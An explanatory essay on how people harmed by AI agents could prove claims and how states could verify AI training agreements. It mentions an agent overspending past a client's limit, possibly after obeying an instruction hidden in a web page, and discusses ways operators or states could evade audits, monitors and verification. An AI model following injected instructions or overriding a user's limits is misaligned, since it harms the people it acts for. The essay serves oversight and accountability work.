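The client who lost money on the $42,000 order has no signed copy of her conversation with the agent. She remembers typing "don't spend more than $10,000 on one company without asking me". She has an account statement showing the purchase, and the broker has a valid proof that the order was at most $50,000. To win compensation, she generally has to show that somebody owed her a duty and broke it, that the breach caused her loss, and how much she lost. The details depend on the country and on whether she sues for breach of contract or for negligence.

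### Duty, breach, causation and damage

The injured person starts by working out who owed her a duty. It could be the broker, the company that made the agent, or both, and their terms may disclaim responsibility, as Robinhood's do for customers' own agents. The proof helps her slightly, because the signature of the broker's governance staff on the limit suggests that the broker had taken on the job of checking order sizes, though not that anyone had agreed to check orders against her instructions.

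The proof doesn't establish breach because it is equally consistent with her account and the broker's. The $42,000 purchase is under $50,000 whether or not she allowed it. To show breach, she needs the text the agent received and a record of what it did with that text. The agent may have dropped her limit when it condensed a long conversation, or it may have followed an instruction hidden in a web page. She may also have typed $100,000 by mistake.

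To show causation, she has to persuade the arbitrator or judge that she would have refused if the agent had asked. The broker might reply that she had approved similar purchases before. The limit proof is irrelevant to this question, but a signed report of which program was running could help her a little, for example if the agent's maker had released a faulty new version that morning.

Damage is the easiest part to prove. The zero-knowledge proof hides only one figure, the size of the order, and her statement shows what she paid. If the shares fell by 20%, she lost $8,400. She can claim all of it if she would otherwise have kept the cash. If an obedient agent would have bought $10,000 of the same shares, she would have lost $2,000 anyway, so her claim is worth $6,400.

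The broker can still use the proof in its defence. If she alleges that the broker had no working limit on order size, the proof is a good answer. It is a poor answer to a complaint about her instructions, but she may struggle to explain why while the broker holds the records of what went wrong. An arbitrator who hears that the broker has a mathematical proof of compliance may also give that proof too much weight.

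The same mathematics would help her if she had written the predicate. Suppose she had signed a $10,000 cap when she connected the agent, and the broker had to prove that each order was either under the cap or had her signed approval. The broker couldn't feasibly have produced that proof for an unapproved $42,000 order, and the missing proof would be strong evidence of breach.

Without such a cap, she has to get the records from the broker. Customer disputes with American brokers usually go to arbitration run by FINRA, whose Discovery Guide lists documents that each side should normally hand over. This helps only if the documents exist. In American federal courts, a party has to preserve relevant electronic records once it should expect a lawsuit, and a judge can presume that lost records were unfavourable to that party if it meant to deprive its opponent of them. That presumption may not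 apply to a firm that never recorded the agent's reasoning, because no record of it was lost.

### The EU's new product liability law

People injured by software in Europe now have a better chance of getting evidence. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. It applies to products that first reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. An older program could probably come under it if an update or its own learning later changes it substantially.

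The trading client couldn't use the Directive even if she lived in Europe. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, nor does it cover discrimination or a breach of privacy by itself. She would have to rely on contract law or investor protection rules, which the Directive leaves in place.

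Suppose instead that an app for planning medicines tells a patient to take 40 milligrams of a drug each day. Her doctor had prescribed 10, and she ends up in hospital. The app's maker has a valid proof that the dose was under a general limit of 50 milligrams. The patient must still prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but the Directive makes this easier:

1. She presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as a screenshot, the prescription and the hospital's notes. The maker then has to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate.
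2. The court can order the maker to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. This can include compiling documents that didn't exist before.
3. If the evidence contains trade secrets, the court can limit who sees it or allow redactions.
4. If the maker doesn't disclose what it should, the court presumes that the app was defective.
5. If the maker does disclose but the case is so technical that proof remains excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.

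The maker can try to rebut either presumption. It can also ask the court to make the patient disclose evidence, which might include her medical history.

Courts would give the maker's proof about the dose some weight, because they consider safety requirements when judging whether a product is defective. But the test is whether the app was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and a 40-milligram dose can be under the general limit and still be dangerous for this patient. Complying with the law is a complete defence only if compliance caused the defect. A proof would also be a poor response to an order to disclose why the app chose 40 milligrams, though it might be enough to show which version of the app was running.

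The European Union tells courts in the Directive's preamble to avoid non-specific searches for irrelevant information. The patient therefore can't browse the maker's files in the hope of finding something odd, as the UK AI Security Institute's investigators could with their own transcripts. But under the same preamble, she doesn't have to explain how an AI system works, or even how its particular features make the case hard to prove.

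Disclosure covers only evidence that the maker has, so a maker that kept its proofs but deleted its conversations would have little to hand over. The patient could then argue that proving her case had become excessively difficult, but the Directive links such difficulty particularly to complexity, and it isn't certain that missing records would be enough. Her case would be stronger if the law required the app to keep logs and the app had no means of doing so, because under the preamble that is a reason to presume a defect. For some medical apps, however, the AI Act's logging duties don't start until August 2028.

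EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany passed its law on 8 October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that Austria's government had still not put a bill to parliament. A directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies, so a patient in a country that missed the deadline may have to sue under the old national law, which the courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

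The new laws may also differ between countries. Reed Smith points out that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which could help claimants there. In Germany, DIHK, the association of chambers of commerce, objected that the government's bill lacked closed proceedings for confidential evidence, and asked whether companies' know-how would still be safe. A proof would meet part of this concern by settling narrow questions before anyone opened a company's files.

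### The right to an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit too low. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached the result. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if disclosure would endanger a trade secret. According to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, Dun & Bradstreet relied on that rule to withhold information such as the logic of its calculation.

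The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against such blanket secrecy in February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a way that lets the customer understand and challenge the decision. A complicated formula isn't enough, because few people could use it, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer can see.

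A proof that the approved model produced the score wouldn't satisfy this ruling, since the customer would learn nothing about the reasons. But a proof could show that an explanation is true. Suppose a lender tells a rejected borrower that it would have approved her if she had earned €300 more a month. She can't check this herself, but the lender could prove that its committed model approves an application identical to hers except for the extra €300. For the small credit model that Scaramuzza and colleagues tested, such a proof would take about a second.

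Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. A person can demand an explanation from the organisation that used the system if the decision significantly affected her and she believes it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The ruling on Dun & Bradstreet concerned automated decisions, so Article 86 should matter most when an official or a loan officer made the final decision with an AI system's help.

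A rejected borrower could ask for an explanation under Article 86, but the trading client couldn't, because share trading isn't on the Act's high-risk list. The borrower may also have to wait until December 2027, when the rules for systems on that list start to apply. Even then, the organisation she may want to sue will write the explanation, so she may still need the records to test it.

### Other people's conversations

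The evidence for a claim is often mixed in with records about people who have nothing to do with it. The New York Times and other publishers have sued OpenAI for using their articles to train its models, and allege that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces those articles. The publishers wanted to see users' conversations, and in May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments to users. The general duty to keep new chats ended that September.

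The two sides then disputed what OpenAI had to produce. They had agreed on a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, but OpenAI wanted to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample in November 2025, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her decision in January 2026. Wang thought that removing identifying details and limiting who could see the logs gave users enough protection. She also accepted that conversations without copied articles could be relevant, for instance to OpenAI's argument that its use of the articles was fair.

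A proof could have protected the users better. OpenAI could have cryptographically committed to all 20 million conversations, run a search program the publishers had approved, and proved how many matches it found. But a program that looks for copied sentences would miss a close paraphrase, and the publishers wouldn't know what it had missed.

Opening a small random sample of the conversations without matches would have helped them estimate how many relevant ones the search had missed. If they read 1,000 and found nothing relevant, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the rest were relevant. In a collection of 20 million, that could still be as many as 60,000 conversations. A judge could reasonably start with the search and the small sample, then order more disclosure if either turned up something important.

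The trading client's request is simpler because she wants her own conversation, so the broker can't easily cite her privacy as a reason to withhold it. The broker would have a stronger privacy argument if she asked for other clients' conversations to show that the agent regularly ignored spending limits. A court could then open sealed records under restrictions, or have the broker prove how many clients' records contained an order above that client's stated limit.

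### Proofs that only one person can check

Once the client has evidence, she has to convince someone else with it, which she can't do with some proofs. For example, a recording of a live exchange in Schnorr's protocol shouldn't convince an outsider, since the prover and the verifier could have agreed on the challenge beforehand and faked the exchange. Gopalakrishna's proofs avoid this problem by using a hash as the challenge.

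*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, March 2026) describes a system in which some proofs are deliberately made impossible to pass on. The system checks whether an agent ran the model it was supposed to run. A replay service runs the declared model again on the recorded input, and a program calculates the share of characters that match in the two outputs. The operator then proves to an auditor that this share is above a threshold, without showing her the input or the outputs. Producing the proof for an output of about 1,000 characters took 0.17 seconds.

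Zhou uses a designated-verifier proof, which is tied to this auditor's public key. One standard version proves that either the outputs match or the prover knows the auditor's secret key. The auditor knows that nobody else has her key, so she concludes that the outputs match. But she could have used her key to make an equally valid proof about outputs that didn't match, so a judge can't tell whether the proof came from the operator or from her.

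Zhou aims to keep the proof within one audit and to prevent a compromised agent from seeking out a lenient verifier. This also benefits privacy, because an operator may answer an auditor more freely if the auditor can't publish evidence that others can verify. But such a proof would be almost useless to the trading client, because the arbitrator would have to rely on the auditor's testimony that she had checked it.

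The auditor should be careful with the proof, because it doesn't show that the replayed output came from the declared model. She has to trust the replay service for that. Models rarely write the same prose twice, so Zhou suggests accepting a match of just 10% for prose. In tests of nine models, outputs from different models matched at 11% of characters on average, so an operator who had swapped the model could often pass. Zhou also proposes combining several measures of similarity, which should catch more substitutions.

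Another part of Zhou's design would be much more useful to the client. A ledger records a hash of each message, and both the sender and the receiver sign the entry. In an investigation, they produce the original messages, and anyone can check these against the hashes. If the client had kept her instruction about the $10,000, she could show the arbitrator the message and the matching entry signed by the agent. The operator couldn't plausibly deny that the agent had received those words. The ledger wouldn't help with messages that nobody had kept, and one missing entry could stop an investigator from tracing everything that followed.

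Bicakci's proposal for AI-assisted grant decisions goes further, because rejected applicants and appeal boards must be able to rely on the evidence. Anyone with the signed bundle for an application can check it against the chip maker's certificates and the agency's published list of approved software, and confirm that nobody changed the scores or written reasons afterwards. An independent timestamp shows that the bundle existed before the dispute. The hashes in the bundle also help an auditor investigate whether the agency dropped part of the application before the model read it.

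An applicant could use the bundle to show that the agency departed from its own procedure. Causation would be harder to prove. In Bicakci's design, a human panel makes the final decision and records it separately, so the bundle might show that the AI system gave her a low score but not that the score was the reason she was denied the grant. She may also have to go through the appeal board to get the bundle, because the agency sends it to the auditor and only a score report to her. Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep the list of approved software, since an agency that keeps its own list has a conflict of interest.

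### When secrecy leaves people with nothing

Courts sometimes refuse to order disclosure of the records. In 2015, a California appeals court let the maker of TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples, withhold its source code from Martell Chubbs, who was facing a murder charge. The prosecution wanted to use the program's results as evidence against him. A proof could be an improvement for someone in that position.

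Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022), a group of lawyers and cryptographers, argue in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that these proofs could let litigants prove a claim or defence without revealing a trade secret. They point out that someone who can't risk revealing the secret may otherwise have to give up a good case. Legal remedies for misuse of the secret come later, if at all, and cost too much for many of the people who need them most.

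In a case like Chubbs's, the company could commit to its program and prove that this version had produced the reported match from the recorded DNA data. The defence would still not know whether the program's method was sound, but it could rule out a swapped version or a result edited by hand. It could also ask the company to run the committed program on samples chosen by the defence and prove those results too. If the program wrongly matched people who had contributed no DNA, the defence could tell the jury. Copyright owners are often in a similar position, and with ZkAudit's copyright test, a photographer would get an answer from a company that would otherwise give her none.

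Claimants can also use such proofs to protect their own privacy. If the maker of the medicine app asked for the patient's full medical history, she could instead prove, using records signed by her hospital, that it contained no earlier diagnosis of the condition she was suing over. The maker would learn what it needed for its defence without reading about her unrelated illnesses.

Proofs may replace disclosure in cases where claimants would otherwise have got the records. Under the EU's Directive, the court orders only necessary and proportionate disclosure. A maker that offers a proof can argue that the documents are no longer necessary, and a judge worried about trade secrets may agree. This would be reasonable if the two sides disagreed only about which version was running, but bad for the patient if they disagreed about why the app chose 40 milligrams. Judges could reduce this risk by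 letting the claimant help write the predicate and come back for documents if the answer raised new questions.

### Harm that nobody notices

The trading client knew about her loss because she saw it on her statement. A patient who takes the wrong dose may blame her illness, and a job applicant may never find out that software rejected him, so neither would know to ask for a proof or a record.

The Directive gives an injured person three years to start a case, counted from when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Her right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, so someone who discovers the harm two years later could still sue but might find that the logs had been deleted.

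Some faults are visible only across many cases. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications from each of two equally reliable groups, and refuses 3,000 from the first and 3,300 from the second. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in 100,000. No single applicant could detect it, because each knows only about her own refusal, and most of the 3,300 would have been refused even at the first group's rate.

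A proof could reveal the pattern without exposing anyone's finances. The lender would commit to all 20,000 applications and prove the refusal rate for each group. But somebody has to think of asking for this comparison, and a regulator or consumer group is more likely to do so than the applicants, who have no particular reason to ask. In the preamble to the Directive, the European Union expects consumer authorities to tell people what they need to know to claim compensation, but the authorities first have to learn about the problem.

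The Directive also allows someone to sue on behalf of several injured people where EU or national law permits this. Courts can treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This rule should suit software well, since copies of one version are usually identical, though an app that learns from each user could be harder to classify. EU countries must also publish final judgments from their appeal courts, and the Commission will collect them in a database, so a patient in Portugal could find out that a court in Germany had already examined the same app. DIHK objected to allowing collective claims in product liability, especially claims funded by outside investors, because it thought this would put Germany at a disadvantage as a place to do business.

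Proving a pattern of unfair refusals doesn't identify the victims. If the lender refused 300 more people from the second group than it should have, each of the 3,300 it refused has about a 9% chance of being one of them. A court would normally require a much higher probability to find that unfair treatment caused a particular person's refusal. To find the 300, the lender could correct its model, run it again on the refused applications, and write to everyone whose result changed, but only if it has kept those applications.

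## Verifying international AI agreements without exposing secrets

A court can order a lender to hand over its records and punish it for refusing, but nobody can do that to a nuclear-armed state. Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would train an AI model above a certain size without a joint safety review. To check this by reading records, each government would need the other's training code, data and model weights. Neither would hand them over, since a rival that copied the weights would have the model. A regulator who isn't satisfied with a broker's proof can ask for the files instead, but a government that rejected its rival's proof would probably get nothing, and there might be no agreement at all.

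*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares international AI agreements to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate but each has a reason to cheat. Suppose each state gets 3 points a year if both keep the agreement and 1 point a year in an open race, while a state that cheats as the other complies gets 5. Over ten years, two states that comply get 30 points each. A state caught cheating after one year gets 5 points, then 1 point a year for nine years of racing, or 14 in all. If it cheated unnoticed for six years, it would get 34, more than it would by complying. So verification can work without making cheating impossible, as long as it exposes cheating soon enough.

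According to Harack and colleagues, states didn't agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Governments that expect AI to decide future wars are unlikely to see secret violations of an AI agreement as a minor threat.

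### Checking a warhead without learning its design

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. If a treaty requires a state to dismantle 1,000 warheads, an inspector needs to know that the objects entering the plant are real warheads. A detailed radiation measurement could confirm this, but it could also help her government copy the design.

The traditional solution is an information barrier, a computer that analyses the measurement and shows the inspector only "pass" or "fail". An American system called CIVET did this with simple hardware that both sides could inspect and software they had developed together. Another, TRIS, used custom hardware to analyse a compressed radiation spectrum.

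Both sides have to trust the computer. The host, the state that owns the warhead, worries that the computer will store the measurement and leak it. The inspector worries that the host has rigged it to pass anything. Letting both sides examine the computer helps only if they can find hidden flaws, and researchers have shown how to sabotage a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya (2026) writes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

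In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge protocol for warheads in the journal *Nature*. The inspector compares each object with a reference warhead by firing neutrons through both and counting how many reach each detector. On its own, the pattern of counts would work like an X-ray of the design. To prevent this, the host secretly loads each detector with some counts beforehand. Suppose the two sides agree that every detector should finish on 1,000, and that a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one of them:

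1. The host loads 700 counts into that detector, and loads the others in the same way.
2. The inspector chooses at random which set of loaded detectors to use on the reference warhead and which to use on the object.
3. If the object is a real warhead, every detector finishes near 1,000. She sees a uniform pattern, which tells her nothing about the design.
4. If the object is an imitation that lets 450 neutrons through, the detector finishes near 1,150. Random variation is only about 32 either way, so the difference stands out.

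The host could try to hide the imitation by loading 550 into its detector. But if the inspector uses that detector on the reference warhead, its total will be near 850. The host has a 50% chance of going undetected once, and about one chance in 1,000 of going undetected ten times in a row. The host also has to vary the loaded number slightly at random, because otherwise the inspector could work out from the variation in the totals how many neutrons had passed through.

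This deals with both sides' worries about the instrument. The detectors can be tubes of gel in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, so there are no electronics to rig. The final count contains no secret as long as the inspector can't read the tubes before the test. But she still has to know that the reference is a real warhead, for example because she picked it from a deployed missile herself. A match with a fake reference would prove nothing, just as a proof about the wrong amount would prove nothing about the order.

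### Declared and undeclared computing

A warhead stays the same while the inspector measures it, whereas a data centre does different work every second. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, therefore concentrate on the chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips for several months, and those chips are much harder to hide than data or algorithms. Each state would declare its large computing clusters and what it used them for, with the sensitive details staying inside hardware that protects them. The inspecting state would then have to establish four things:

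- The other state did the work it declared.
- That work followed the rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
- There are no large clusters that it failed to declare.

A cheat will exploit whichever check is easiest to get around. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a careful cheat would build one. Adding an independent method with a 50% chance of finding it would raise the overall chance from 20% to 60%.

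Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle establish all four points by itself, so verification could still succeed if one layer failed.

| Layer | How it could reveal a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips keep traces of what they ran | The inspecting state may not trust the chip's supplier |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
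| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much computing took place, and trusted machines rerun samples | The estimates are imprecise |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report a breach | A government may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Staff contradict one another or let something slip | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, hackers and intercepted messages reveal it | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

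They judge that states could probably get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially. For example, if sensors measured the activity of a 100,000-chip cluster to within 3%, a state could still hide the work of 3,000 chips, enough to count as large-scale under the paper's definition. Putting a sensor on every chip would mean making and installing millions of them.

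### Which agreements states could verify

How much this matters depends on what states want to agree on. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues estimated which kinds of agreements states could verify immediately and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable at once? | Verifiable after five years? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
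| Pooling resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

These estimates are based on pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small data centres and that treaties may have to cover military and intelligence uses. Agreements on weapons are rated hard to verify because weapons move around and governments are secretive about them. The agreement between the United States and China to limit training counts as regulating computing in data centres, so by these estimates the two countries couldn't have verified it in 2025 but might be able to by 2030.

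Their plan depends on a neutral data centre, which the parties would build, maintain and guard together. A state's own data centres would produce commitments to their code, data and model weights. The state would later reveal some of this material inside the neutral centre, where programs would check it against the commitments, test it against the rules, and release only the results. The commitments could come from security features that some AI chips already have, or from new devices in the network. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build such devices within months, but they leave open how long installing them everywhere would take and how much it would cost.

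The parties would also have to inspect and monitor each other's hardware, and agree on where to put the neutral centre. The location could be difficult to negotiate, because the host country could seize the centre if the agreement collapsed.

### Recording everything and checking a sample

Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, drops the shared data centre and any chip that both states would have to trust. The June draft describes a system that inspectors could add to existing data centres:

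1. A network tap copies the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI machines. It hashes the traffic without interpreting it.
2. The hashes go to both states. The inspected state checks that they match its own copy of the traffic, so that the tap can't smuggle out anything else.
3. The inspected state keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it, and lists what each stretch of traffic contained.
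4. The inspecting state later picks hashes at random. The inspected state must supply the matching data to a small, isolated cluster inside its own facility.
5. The cluster contains at least three sets of computers. Each state trusts one set, and a third party trusts another. All of them rerun the work and test it against the rules.
6. If they agree, a brief result goes to both states. If they don't, nothing comes out and an investigation begins.

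Both sides need to inspect only simple parts that carry or block signals. For example, a common type of fibre splitter is made of glass strands fused together, which an inspector can check under a microscope. The inspected state uses its own equipment to resend the tap's signals at different times, to prevent messages from being hidden in their timing. The inspecting state gets a copy of the output, so it can see whether the inspected state changed anything.

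The computers must reproduce the original results exactly, which is hard because chips round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. A chip that keeps only three digits gets 100 for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 if it adds from left to right, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. The inspected state therefore has to record details such as the software version and how many requests the machines processed together.

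Cankaya would like the system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The design is unfinished, and some of its parts don't exist yet. It also assumes that guards and shielding can stop the inspected state from communicating with its machines by any route that avoids the taps. Even if all of this worked, inspectors would learn nothing about data centres they didn't know existed.

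Zero-knowledge proofs are the fallback plan. If they improve enough, the inspected state could use them to prove that its sampled work followed the rules, without any machine under its rival's control handling the secret data. Sampling makes this more realistic because the state would need proofs for thousands of pieces of work rather than all of them.

### Proving a training run

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné, Nguyen and Wang are more optimistic about proofs. Baker and colleagues had reported an estimate that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the training itself. Peigné and colleagues estimate that a different design would add only 2 to 10% to the developer's cost. They think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, while they expect specially designed verification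 chips to take six to ten years.

Before training, the developer commits to its training data, its starting weights and a description of the procedure. It then proves that it performed one step, using examples that the auditor picks at random. As training continues, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results while a network tap hashes the traffic between machines. The auditor can later challenge any step. The developer then repeats that step on ordinary chips and proves that randomly chosen results are correct and match the hashes.

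This takes less computation because the proof checks only those chosen results instead of redoing the whole calculation. Checking 4,605 numbers in a table would almost certainly reveal a change to 1% of them, but a change to one in 10,000 would go undetected about 63% of the time. Even with this shortcut, the paper's figures imply that proving one step of a model with 405 billion parameters would take 1,024 chips about seven hours.

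The proof could include a treaty limit. If the limit were 10²⁵ operations and each step used 4 × 10¹⁹, the developer would reach the limit after 250,000 steps and couldn't produce a valid proof for the next step. The auditor could check the proof without seeing the model's design.

The cost and the timetable are estimates, and nobody has run the complete system. The largest part of the cost comes from making the chips add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné and colleagues base their estimate of it on a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips, but Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter model on 16,384. They also acknowledge that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights, for a complete language model using the arithmetic that AI chips use. They aim to demonstrate one first on a model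 with one million parameters. If that proved impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

The first version would also not cover models that use only part of their network for each word, reinforcement learning after the main training, or training spread over several data centres. Leading developers rely on all three, so a state could comply with the proof system while doing much of its most important work outside it. All three gaps need further research, though two might be easier to close than the third.

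The design still needs the tap because, without independent evidence, a developer could make up a consistent set of hashes for training that never took place. The proofs would replace the isolated cluster in Cankaya's system, but inspectors would still have to visit the data centre to install and guard the taps.

Some researchers try to prove less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes how to prove that hidden weights achieve a claimed score on chosen test sequences, without proving the training steps. This would help show that a model is as good as its developer says, but not how much computing went into it. *Training Witnesses* (2026) keeps a compact record of every step for occasional challenges. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* would let a data centre show that it isn't training a frontier model, by relying on a property of answering users' questions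 that frontier training lacks. This may be the most useful of the three for a treaty, because a state could keep its AI services running while proving that it had stopped frontier training.

### Questions the inspector can't ask

The UK AI Security Institute's inquiry into Mythos 5 depended on people reading the model's transcripts. A foreign inspector using an isolated cluster couldn't read such transcripts. Baker and colleagues consider letting human inspectors design new tests based on earlier results, but the inspectors would learn a little more about the other state's secrets from each result. One precaution would be to keep volunteer inspectors physically isolated.

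An AI inspector could ask follow-up questions inside the cluster and then have its memory wiped. It might miss things or be misled by text the inspected state planted in the records, and both states would have to trust it.

Cankaya's design preserves an important feature of an open investigation by letting inspectors run new programs on old records. A state that cheats in 2027 would have to evade software written in 2030. But the inspected state must have kept the data, and the secure hardware can check that both states have signed a program before running it, so a state with something to hide could refuse to sign. The agreement should therefore fix in advance how many new tests each side can demand and what happens if the other refuses.

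Keeping the data threatens ordinary users' privacy. If the agreement banned certain uses of AI, the cluster would have to search people's conversations for them, and computers supplied by the Chinese government might check the chats of a person in Ohio. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping such data for only a few days, exempting small users, or letting large customers store their own records. Short retention would protect users but hinder later investigations. Storage itself would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running the model.

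### Convincing allies and the public

In 1962, the United States showed the United Nations photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba, which other governments could judge. A failed check in an isolated cluster would be much less persuasive to them. The accused state could say that its rival had rigged the computers, and a third country would have none of its own inside to check with. The warhead protocol has the same limitation, since a recording of it shouldn't convince an outsider, just as a recording of a live exchange in Schnorr's protocol shouldn't.

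A zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check would be better evidence. Peigné and colleagues expect theirs to be about 200 kilobytes, so an ally or a university could verify it easily. Those verifiers would still have to trust the people who installed the tap. And a proof works best for showing compliance. If a state fails to produce one, outsiders know that something went wrong but not whether the state broke the agreement.

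Citizens may learn even less. Two governments could agree on a weak rule, verify it perfectly and announce that all was well. They might also keep a breach quiet, for example to protect a trade deal. Publishing the rules, the checking software and the number of failed checks would help the public notice either problem without revealing anyone's model weights. Baker and colleagues see a case for keeping some test details secret, since a state that knew all of them could prepare for the tests. Secrecy seems reasonable for test questions but not for the rule itself.

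An international body could represent countries that have no data centres to inspect. States might trust it more than they trust a rival, but it would take time to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major power.

### When a failed check could be an accident

Cheating and faulty chips can produce the same mismatch. Peigné and colleagues cite evidence that AI chips make an undetected error about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 hours of use. At that rate, a training run of ten million chip-hours would contain between 100 and 1,000 errors. They warn that a skilled cheat could disguise deliberate changes as chip errors.

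Suppose an honest developer's run contains 500 errors and the auditor's sample catches 1% of them. The auditor should expect about five mismatches, so finding five is no sign of cheating. If the errors are independent, she would find 15 or more only about once in 4,000 runs. Finding that many would justify an investigation, but a state that caused an extra two or three mismatches would probably go undetected.

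Cankaya cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical signs. But if states can always blame a malfunction, the checks won't deter them. Cankaya proposes measuring the normal rate of false alarms before the agreement starts and settling in advance how to investigate, although the draft leaves the investigation itself for later work.

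Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly tough steps. The inspecting state would first ask for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those used in arms control. It could then check the suspicious site more intensively, allow a few people to see more of the data, or demand that the other state switch off some of its chips during the investigation. Partial penalties for unexplained failures would discourage a state from building up a large violation out of many small ones. But a state confident of its innocence has the same reason to resist these steps as a guilty one, because each exposes more of its secrets.

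### Whistleblowers, spies and challenge inspections

People can report things that nobody thought to test for. An engineer might mention a second building, or a manager's order to label military work as weather research. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, what their employer has declared. They also suggest regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors, so that the employees' government can't easily silence them. Rewards and anonymity would encourage employees to speak.

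Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If everyone who knew about a secret training run had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, a group of 200 would expose it about 87% of the time, and a group of ten would expose it about 10% of the time. However, a government would choose its most loyal staff and watch them closely, and AI is reducing the number of engineers it needs.

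Interviews could catch people lying even if they do not intend to inform on their government, since a group has to keep their accounts consistent. Inspectors could limit their questions to agreed topics to protect other secrets. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors for this purpose because governments could abuse them.

Intelligence agencies can search without the other state's permission, which makes them especially useful for finding hidden data centres. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than its own inspections. A country with a small intelligence service could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, because each would want to catch the other. But an agency may not be able to publish its evidence without exposing a spy, so intelligence is often better for deciding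 where to look than for persuading anyone else.

Personnel-based methods also strengthen the technical ones. To get around a network tap, a state needs people to find a flaw, alter the equipment and keep quiet about it. Harack and colleagues don't think personnel-based methods are reliable enough to support a major agreement on their own, but governments could set them up sooner than the technical systems.

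A challenge inspection would let a state act on a tip. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspected state can't refuse, but it can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate what the inspectors see. Only a three-quarters vote of the treaty's executive council can stop the inspection. Peigné and colleagues note that no state has ever used this procedure. Governments may fear the political damage of accusing another state and finding nothing, or worry that the accused state will respond with a request of its own.

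For AI, such inspections would help most with undeclared data centres, which taps and proofs can't detect. Inspectors could count the chips, follow the cables and measure the power supply without reading anything on the machines. A state might wipe its disks before the inspectors arrived, but it would struggle to remove thousands of chips and the equipment that powers and cools them. Inspections would work less well against training spread over many small sites.

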